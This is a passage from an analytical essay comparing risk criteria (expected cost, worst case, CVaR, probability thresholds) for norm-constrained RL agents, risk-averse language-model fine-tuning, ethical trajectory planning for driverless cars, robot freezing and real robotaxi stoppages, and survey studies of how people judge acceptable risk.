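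The gap was larger on Sustainability. At a reward of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agent and 3.73 for the capped one. Singh and colleagues also report that the budget agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes and the capped agent in 55%. The budget agent's two figures can't both describe a single pool of episodes, because if a tenth of them had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The figures would be consistent if the 10% were the share with *any* violation, or if the researchers averaged results from seeds that behaved very differently. One Sustainability seed did collapse, and the agents made little use of their budget, so this result is less secure than the size of the gap suggests.

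Proportional Force did not test the methods at all. Even the agent with no rule hardly ever attacked from a distance.

The budget agent had a different objective from the others and could also see its running totals. To separate these effects, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to an agent trained with weights. At a reward of 32.5, it averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted agent with a reward of 32.9. The budget agent had a lower tail average despite its higher reward, which suggests that its advantage came from the objective.

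Raising the budget from one killing to two increased the tail average to 1.50, while the reward fell slightly, from 34.2 to 34.0. With a budget of four, the tail average was 2.10 and the reward was 33.2. Most of the benefit of breaking the rule seems to come from the first killing.

### What a count leaves out

The budget agent still maximises its average score across episodes. Suppose it has used its one violation and expects a reward of 33. A shortcut would add 1 point but might cause a second violation, which would lower the score by nearly 35. The shortcut is worth taking if the chance of a second violation is below about 3%. Because the score penalises going over budget but doesn't forbid it, a remote risk would not stop this agent from acting.

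However, the budget counts every violation equally, so an agent with a budget of one may kill either a snail or a cow. If the hospital robot had a budget for injuries, a bruise would use up as much of it as a death. A designer could instead set the budget in units of violation cost, so that it allows a bruise at 50 but not a serious injury at 3,000. Singh and colleagues did not test this version, so their experiment compares many violations with few, but does not compare a rare severe violation with a likely minor one.

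Training with ranked norms can also leave the worst episodes unconstrained. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, gives an algorithm that finds punishments large enough to make a learning agent respect a ranking of norms. The paper proves that, when the norms do not conflict, a fully compliant plan minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. Each violation adds 1 to this count before discounting. Because the result concerns an expected value, it does not limit how many violations occur in one episode.

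In simple games, ranks and weights may produce the same behaviour. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained an agent to play a version of Pac-Man in which it must not eat ghosts, although eating them raises its score. Weighted and ranked training led to the same policy, whatever the size of the punishment.

### Rewards and tasks given up

Every method earned about 16% less reward than the unrestricted agent when it obeyed No Killing almost perfectly. At a budget of one killing, the budget agent lost 2.9 points and the capped agent lost 2.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Tightening the tail therefore caused no measurable extra loss of reward.

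A reward total does not show whether the agent left an important task undone. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measured this directly with planning agents, which do not learn. In each of 1,000 random scenarios, a rescue vehicle must reach an assigned victim before a deadline and bring them to safety. A norm forbids entering hazard zones.

When crossing a hazard took no extra time, an agent that ignored the norm completed every assigned rescue, while one that followed it completed 81.1%. Counting only norm violations would give the norm-following agent a perfect record, even though it failed nearly one rescue in five. When crossing a hazard took extra time, the norm-following agent completed more rescues than the other, 81.3% compared with 72.6%, because driving through hazards used up the time before the deadline.

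The norm may not account for all the missed rescues. The norm-keeping agent avoids a hazard by changing only its next move, without planning a new route, so a better planner might have reached more victims in time. The hazards are also visible and entering one is a certain violation, so the experiment measures the rescues lost by obeying a strict norm, not by avoiding remote risks.

Another agent was allowed to stop for other victims only if it could still reach the assigned one. It completed as many assigned rescues as the simple norm-keeper. An agent that followed the same norm without this restriction completed only 50.7% of its assigned rescues when hazards took no extra time.

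### Training on the tail itself

Singh and colleagues use CVaR to measure their agents, not to train them. They mention two earlier methods that limit bad outcomes during training. Chow and co-authors (2018) limited the CVaR of an agent's cost, or the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. Sauté RL (Sootla and co-authors, 2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations and is designed to keep the agent within that budget with probability one. A limit this strict can leave an agent unable to act, as a flat ban on risk does.

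More recent experiments apply these ideas to language models. Developers commonly train a language model to raise its average score from a second model, which has learned from human judgments. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that good answers can then offset toxic ones in the average. They instead trained two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on the worst-scoring share of answers. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity.

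A model trained only on its failures may never learn what a good answer looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started with models already trained on good examples, trained them on all their answers at first, and gradually narrowed the training to the worst ones. The resulting models scored higher than conventionally trained ones, particularly on the most negative and toxic prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of training at several tail levels, using a small, 70-million-parameter model. The table compares a model trained on the worst 10% of answers with one trained on the worst 90%, which is close to training on the average. The columns show average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Higher scores are better.

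| Trained on | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, training on the tail improved both the tail average and the broader average. On film reviews, it raised the tail average but lowered the broader one, although these scores vary so much between seeds that the drop may be chance. Liu and colleagues then trained a single model whose tail level the user can set for each request, and it performed nearly as well as the separately trained models. Just describing the desired risk level to an untrained model worked poorly, with a harmlessness score of 0.98 over the worst 20%.

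The choice of which outcomes the tail is drawn from matters as much as the tail's size. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, then average across prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always produces a harmful answer, with a cost of 1, and no other prompt ever does. The average of the separate CVaRs is 0.001 at any tail level, the same as the expected cost. If the designer pooled all the answers first, the CVaR at 10% would be 0.01. Averaging across prompts therefore lets harmless prompts offset harmful ones, which CVaR was supposed to prevent.

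Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm. Like Tarsney, they use stochastic dominance. The trained model should dominate a reference model, with less harm counting as better. They report that their method produced less harmful answers than one that limits average harm, including on a test unlike the training data, and that its helpfulness was competitive.

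The constraint Chittepu and colleagues use in training is weaker than full stochastic dominance. It compares the two models' cost distributions from mildest to most harmful and adds up the gaps wherever the trained model is better, ignoring places where it is worse. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 2, and the trained model has a cost of 1 in 99% of cases and 50 in the rest. The gaps in the trained model's favour add up to 0.99, so it would satisfy a requirement of 0.9 despite a much worse tail. The designer can also give more weight to the harmful end, which makes it harder to meet the constraint with improvements elsewhere.

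### Harms too rare to learn from

In Craftax, the agents had plenty of violations to learn from. An episode lasted about 330 steps in testing, so a billion training steps is roughly 3 million episodes. Even at its final rate of 0.4%, the budget agent would have gone over its limit about 12,000 times, whereas a harm that occurred once in a million episodes would have come up about three times.

Testing has the same limitation. The budget agent never killed three creatures in any of about 2,400 episodes, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 800 episodes.

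The language-model experiments also concern fairly common failures. Chaudhary and colleagues deliberately include enough difficult cases in each training batch, and the smallest tail Liu and colleagues train on is 10%. CVaR at 10% can multiply the weight of a rare failure by ten, but only if the failure appears in the sample.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that successful training makes the remaining failures harder to correct. Standard methods directly lower the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, so the model gets fewer corrections as bad answers become rarer. A one-in-a-million failure still matters for a system that handles billions of requests.

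They therefore train a second model to look for bad answers. It aims to produce each answer in proportion to

(probability under the main model) × e^(−β × reward)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on low-reward answers. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and a reward of −5, and all other answers have a reward of 5. With β = 1, the bad answer would make up about 69% of what the second model produces. The training then lowers the main model's probability of giving it, while ordinary training on the main model's own answers keeps the average reward up.

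Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a single prompt with continuations of at most two tokens (short pieces of text), where they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. Under standard training, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With the second model, it kept falling to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Tests on two larger models, with 135 million and about a billion parameters, used 20,000 training prompts. The method again gave a better trade-off between average performance and the chance of a very bad answer, even though the main model received only half as many updates to allow for the compute used by the second model. But these tests sampled at most 50,000 answers from each trained model. A one-in-a-million failure would appear in only about one test in twenty, so the experiments do not measure the rare failures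 that motivate them.

The method may also work less well when a model rarely gives bad answers, which is where it is most needed, because the second model then has few examples from which to learn what to look for. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to produce harmful answers is itself dangerous if someone steals or leaks it.

Robot designers who can control the simulation can also make dangerous situations more common in it. In the hospital's main corridor, where someone steps out in 2% of runs, 1,000 simulated runs contain one injury on average. If the designer makes someone step out in half the runs, there will be about 25 injuries. Counting each run in which someone steps out as 0.04 of a run (0.02 / 0.5) restores the correct average. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method for training on CVaR, by Greenberg et al., that relies on a similar adjustable setting.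 The method requires the designer to know in advance what makes an accident likely.

Missing examples can also distort the score an agent learns from. In a side experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced their formula with one fitted to comparisons between recorded episodes. No episode recorded for Proportional Force had more than one violation. At a game reward of 40, the fitted score was −26.2 for one violation and −21.9 for three, so an agent that had broken the rule once would have scored better by breaking it twice more.

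## Driving systems and what people judge acceptable

A driver who overtakes a cyclist accepts a small chance of seriously injuring someone in order to avoid a delay. Drivers make this trade many times a day, and many also break minor rules, for example by crossing a solid line to give the cyclist more room. Makers of driverless cars have to decide in advance how their cars will handle these choices.

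### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes one such method, which was published as open-source software. At each time step, the car's planner generates many trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. It calculates the risk that each trajectory poses to every road user nearby and sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. From the highest level that contains any trajectories, it selects the one with the lowest value on its cost function.

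Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the uncertainty of its predictions gives the probability. The harm to a road user A in a collision with B depends mainly on how abruptly A's velocity would change:

change in A's velocity = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A curve that the researchers fitted to American crash records converts the change in velocity into a number between 0 and 1, based on the probability of serious injury.

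The harm figure counts all serious injuries the same. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately decline to say whether death is worse than a disabling lifelong injury. A collision likely to cause a bruise adds to the figure only through its small chance of seriously injuring someone. The planner's cost function adds up only risk, discomfort and lost time, so it has no term for the car's own minor rule-breaking.

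The planner calculates the risk to each road user at each moment of a trajectory and keeps only the highest value for each. Adding the values up would count the same danger repeatedly, because a cyclist who is in the way at one moment is probably still in the way at the next. But the highest value is only a lower bound on the total risk, so driving close beside a cyclist for five seconds can score the same as passing in one second.

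### Five principles and four criteria

Geisslinger and colleagues build five ethical principles into the planner. Two of them resemble criteria that the hospital robot could use, and a third resembles a limit on expected violation cost:

| Principle | Effect on the choice of trajectory | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | Adds the average of all road users' risks to the cost | Expected cost |
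| Priority for the worst-off | Adds the greatest possible harm to anyone, whatever its probability | Worst case |
| Equal treatment | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users | None |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger | None |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Excludes trajectories above a limit if a better level is available | Limit on expected violation cost |

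No principle averages over the worst cases, as CVaR does, and none ignores improbable harms.

The planner only loosely follows a worst-case rule. It predicts positions with a normal distribution, which gives every position some probability, so a strict worst-case rule would count a collision with everyone nearby on every trajectory. In this planner, the worst harm is only one term in a weighted sum. Because that term leaves out probability, it can be far larger than the others. A possible harm of 0.5, for example, would be 250 times an average risk of 0.002. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power, γ. With γ = 9, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.002, but a harm of 0.8 still counts as 0.134, so γ largely determines whether the car acts on averages or on worst cases.

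The equality principle addresses who bears the risk, which all four criteria leave out. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger, a cyclist and an oncoming driver risks of 0.001, 0.005 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.003. The first has the lower average, 0.002 against 0.003, but its average difference between pairs is 0.0033, while the second's is 0. If the two terms have equal weight and nothing else differs, the planner selects the second trajectory, which carries 50% more total risk but does not put most of it on the cyclist.

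Responsibility has the opposite effect, making some people's risk count for less. A pedestrian who runs in front of the car to make it stop gets a score, *r*, between 0 and 1, and the planner subtracts *r* times that person's risk from the total. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts. The formula as written does not quite achieve this, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the reduction. With four road users and an *r* of 0.5, raising the pedestrian's risk would lower the combined value of these two terms. Dividing both by the same number would fix this, which is presumably what the researchers intended.

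### When no trajectory meets the limit

The maximum acceptable risk is a limit on probability times harm. In the paper's example, a car is not allowed to overtake a group of cyclists because the risk exceeds the limit and the car can stay behind them. Risk below the limit still counts in the cost, as it does in Barrington's Filtered Maximization. Unlike that rule, the planner also covers cases where every option exceeds the limit. It then uses the best remaining level and compares trajectories by risk alone, ignoring time and comfort until an acceptable trajectory is available again.

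The fallback ensures that the planner always has an answer, but a very low limit can still paralyse the car. Standing still may be the only trajectory that meets the limit, and the car must then wait even if traffic builds up behind it. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the limit and do not propose one themselves, but they point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances already imply some acceptable level of risk. The limit also applies to each manoeuvre separately, so small risks can add up over a day's driving.

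### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. One planner weighted their principles equally, a "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to a similar risk as the selfish planner did, but greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in the simulated accidents broadly followed the same pattern, except that the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

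The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. Because the other principles had equal weights throughout, the results cannot show what any one of them contributed.

A variant of the planner shows that total harm and harm to the most vulnerable can move in opposite directions. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a penalty for high total risk and a better prediction network, then ran both versions on 2,000 scenarios:

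| Planner | Scenarios completed | Total harm | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 22.35 | 3.11 |
| Variant | 77.95% | 18.16 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on total risk may be too high. The rise could also be due to chance, since it amounts to 0.34 and a single collision can score up to 1.

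### Ranking safety above traffic rules

Other driving systems rank safety above traffic rules and comfort, as Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks do. In an early example, *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained a simulated car to drive on multilane roads and through intersections. The car compares actions one objective at a time, in order of rank, allowing some slack on each.

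Separate objectives help with events that rarely occur in training. A car that explores at random may rarely reach an intersection, so it may never learn the rules there. With Li and Czarnecki's method, the car can instead explore on one objective while higher-ranked objectives still restrict its actions.

The slack applies at every step, and the losses add up. If the car discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the total loss is guaranteed to be at most the slack divided by 1 − γ. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 1. A collision in this system counts as a loss of exactly 1, so the guarantee would still hold if the car were certain to crash. To keep the added collision risk to about 0.001, the slack would have to be 0.00001. Li and Czarnecki acknowledge that neural networks estimate such values very inaccurately, so the errors could easily be larger than the slack.

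### Why robots freeze in crowds

Geisslinger and colleagues write that a car has to accept some risk of collision to avoid the freezing robot problem. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, for robots that move through crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

Growing uncertainty seems to explain this. Suppose a robot knows a pedestrian's walking speed only to within about 0.3 metres per second. Without new observations, its estimate of the pedestrian's position is off by about 1.5 metres after five seconds. If the robot allows twice that margin on each side, it must avoid a strip six metres wide, and a few such strips fill a room. Engineers often respond to uncertainty by shrinking the area a robot may enter, but Akella and colleagues note that shrinking it too far makes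 the robot waste time looking for other routes.

But better predictions do not solve the problem. Trautman's later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In reality the people would move apart, as they do for each other in crowds, but the planner treats their paths as fixed.

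Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that modelled people as making room for the robot performed about as well as a human operating it remotely, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner without that assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its evasive manoeuvres could themselves be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while avoiding people.

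The choice of risk criterion can't correct such a model. Suppose bumping into someone costs 50 and waiting costs 5. If the model predicts that a collision is certain, the robot waits under all four criteria. The criteria disagree only if the model allows for people stepping aside. If that lowers the chance of a collision to 2%, the robot faces the hospital robot's choice between the waiting room and staying put. It sets off under expected cost or a 0.2% probability threshold, and waits under the worst case or CVaR at 5%.

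Repeated planning can also keep a robot in place. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that recalculates its plan every cycle and each time scores doing nothing as slightly better than setting off. Suppose setting off carries a risk penalty of 3 and each second of waiting adds a penalty of 1. A planner that looks only one second ahead always waits, so after a minute the robot has accumulated a penalty of 60 to avoid one of 3.

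### Robotaxis that stopped

Driverless taxis have stopped in large numbers on public streets. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their many requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

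In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

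Such a queue can grow quickly. If remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one will wait six minutes. An estimate of the cost of asking for help based on an ordinary day, when answers come promptly, would have been far too low. The delays were also not independent. The law researchers at Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system which treats each car separately may have difficulty clearing such a jam. The cafeteria robot had a similar weakness, since its planner treated everyone's movements as independent.

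Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports from a later hearing that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

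Three cases in 1,593 stops is about 0.19%. A planner that ignored outcomes with a probability below 0.2% would have treated all of those stops as harmless to emergency services. A worst-case planner that took account of ambulances could no longer treat stopping as the safe choice. Expected cost would include the delays only if the designer had counted them.

We cannot tell from the halts which criterion the cars used. The immediate cause in San Francisco was an instruction to wait for an answer after requesting confirmation, which Waymo says it introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. A planner could follow that instruction under any of the four criteria. Waymo has since begun notifying its cars when a district has lost power, so they request confirmation less often. This gives the cars more information without necessarily changing their risk criterion.

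On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system malfunction", the news agency AP reported. Caixin Global (2026) adds that a suspected failure triggered safety stops and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Some of the cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Stopping is a common fallback when a driving system fails, but on a fast road it puts passengers at risk of being hit from behind.

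Cars can also continue when they should stop. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction. The Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated incursions into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, so the regulator was acting on the danger rather than on harm. A week after the ban took effect, the company paused its service in San Francisco because several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). More cautious driving might have kept the cars out of the construction zones, but it could also have caused more jams.

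### Do people average, avoid the worst case or ignore small chances?

If society is to set the acceptable level of risk, as Geisslinger and colleagues propose, it helps to know how people judge risks. The hospital robot's four routes could serve as a test, because each criterion selects a different one. An experimenter could also change a single probability and see whether people's judgments change. Suppose an option's only possible harm is one serious injury. Its score would change as follows:

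| Change in the chance of injury | Expected cost | Worst case | CVaR at 5% | Ignoring chances below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | Doubles | No change | No change | Doubles |
| From 0.01% to 0.1% | Rises tenfold | No change | Rises tenfold | Stays at zero |
| From zero to 0.01% | Rises slightly | Jumps to the maximum | Rises slightly | Stays at zero |

Experiments on driving give some evidence against the worst-case criterion. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports that people were more likely to want a car to save pedestrians at its driver's expense when the pedestrians' risk was higher. People who considered only the worst possible outcome would not have responded to the size of the risk.

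People also tended to favour saving the pedestrians before the pedestrians' risk was as high as the driver's. Averaging can explain this if there are several pedestrians, because five pedestrians with a 20% risk each have the same expected number of injuries as one driver who is certain to be hurt. But people may also believe that pedestrians deserve extra protection because they did not bring the car onto the road, which would produce the same answers.

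Neither result settles whether people ignore small chances. Only the second and third rows of the table could settle this, and nearly all the risks in everyday driving are as small as the ones in those rows. Behaviour outside the laboratory is ambiguous too. People drive friends to the airport despite the remote chance of killing a pedestrian, either because they ignore the risk or because they judge that the trip is worth it. Drivers who slow down near a school are evidently not ignoring the risk, although they may also fear a fine.

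People also care about who bears the risk. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl (2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*) asked participants to choose a driverless car's manoeuvres on an interactive picture of the road. Their choices differed significantly from those that would simply minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

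This seems to conflict with an earlier study that Geisslinger and colleagues cite, which found that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. The two findings are compatible if people accept a slightly higher risk for themselves in ordinary traffic but would not buy a car that might sacrifice them. People may also accept more risk for themselves when answering a survey than when buying a car.

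People may instead judge manoeuvres by whether the car leaves its path, whatever the risks. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) tested this with scenarios in which someone was certain to die. In one study, the car would kill one person if it kept its course and another if it swerved. A second study, with 848 participants, swapped who would die in each case. Participants took the view of the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and answered either intuitively or after deliberation.

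About a quarter of participants in each study sacrificed the pedestrian, so the default path had little influence overall. The largest difference was in the control condition with deliberation, where the share fell from 38.1% to 29.1% when killing the pedestrian required the car to swerve. The second study had about 141 people in each of its six groups. If the first study's groups were of similar size, chance could easily produce this gap.

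### What such judgments can justify

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments with simulated driving and similar tasks, quotes the view that any ethical decision system should be based on decisions people make in the same context. Virtual reality helps researchers study these decisions because participants have to react while driving a simulated car.

But it is unclear why reactions should be the standard. Geisslinger and colleagues note that human drivers mostly act on instinct and do not reason about risk. A driver who swerves in half a second may be acting on reflex and might reject the same choice after a minute's thought. Designers have much longer than that to decide how the software should behave. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgment, which would at least let someone question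 an intuition that rests on a mistake about the probabilities.

Designers can learn from surveys which cars people would tolerate on their streets, and surveys may reveal concerns that a formula leaves out, as Krügel and Uhl's does. But a survey cannot show that a popular distribution of risk is fair. If 900 respondents drive and 100 cycle, a majority could favour a planner that saves the drivers time by putting most of the danger on the cyclists. The equality principle is meant to prevent that result, but a vote among road users could remove the principle.

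Surveys are also a poor way to choose the maximum acceptable risk directly, because few people have a considered preference between a limit of one in a million per manoeuvre and one of one in ten million. Asking about the consequences would be easier. In a city where driverless cars make a million risky manoeuvres a day, the first limit would allow up to 365 expected serious injuries a year and the second up to about 37. Respondents could then say how much extra journey time they would accept for the lower limit.
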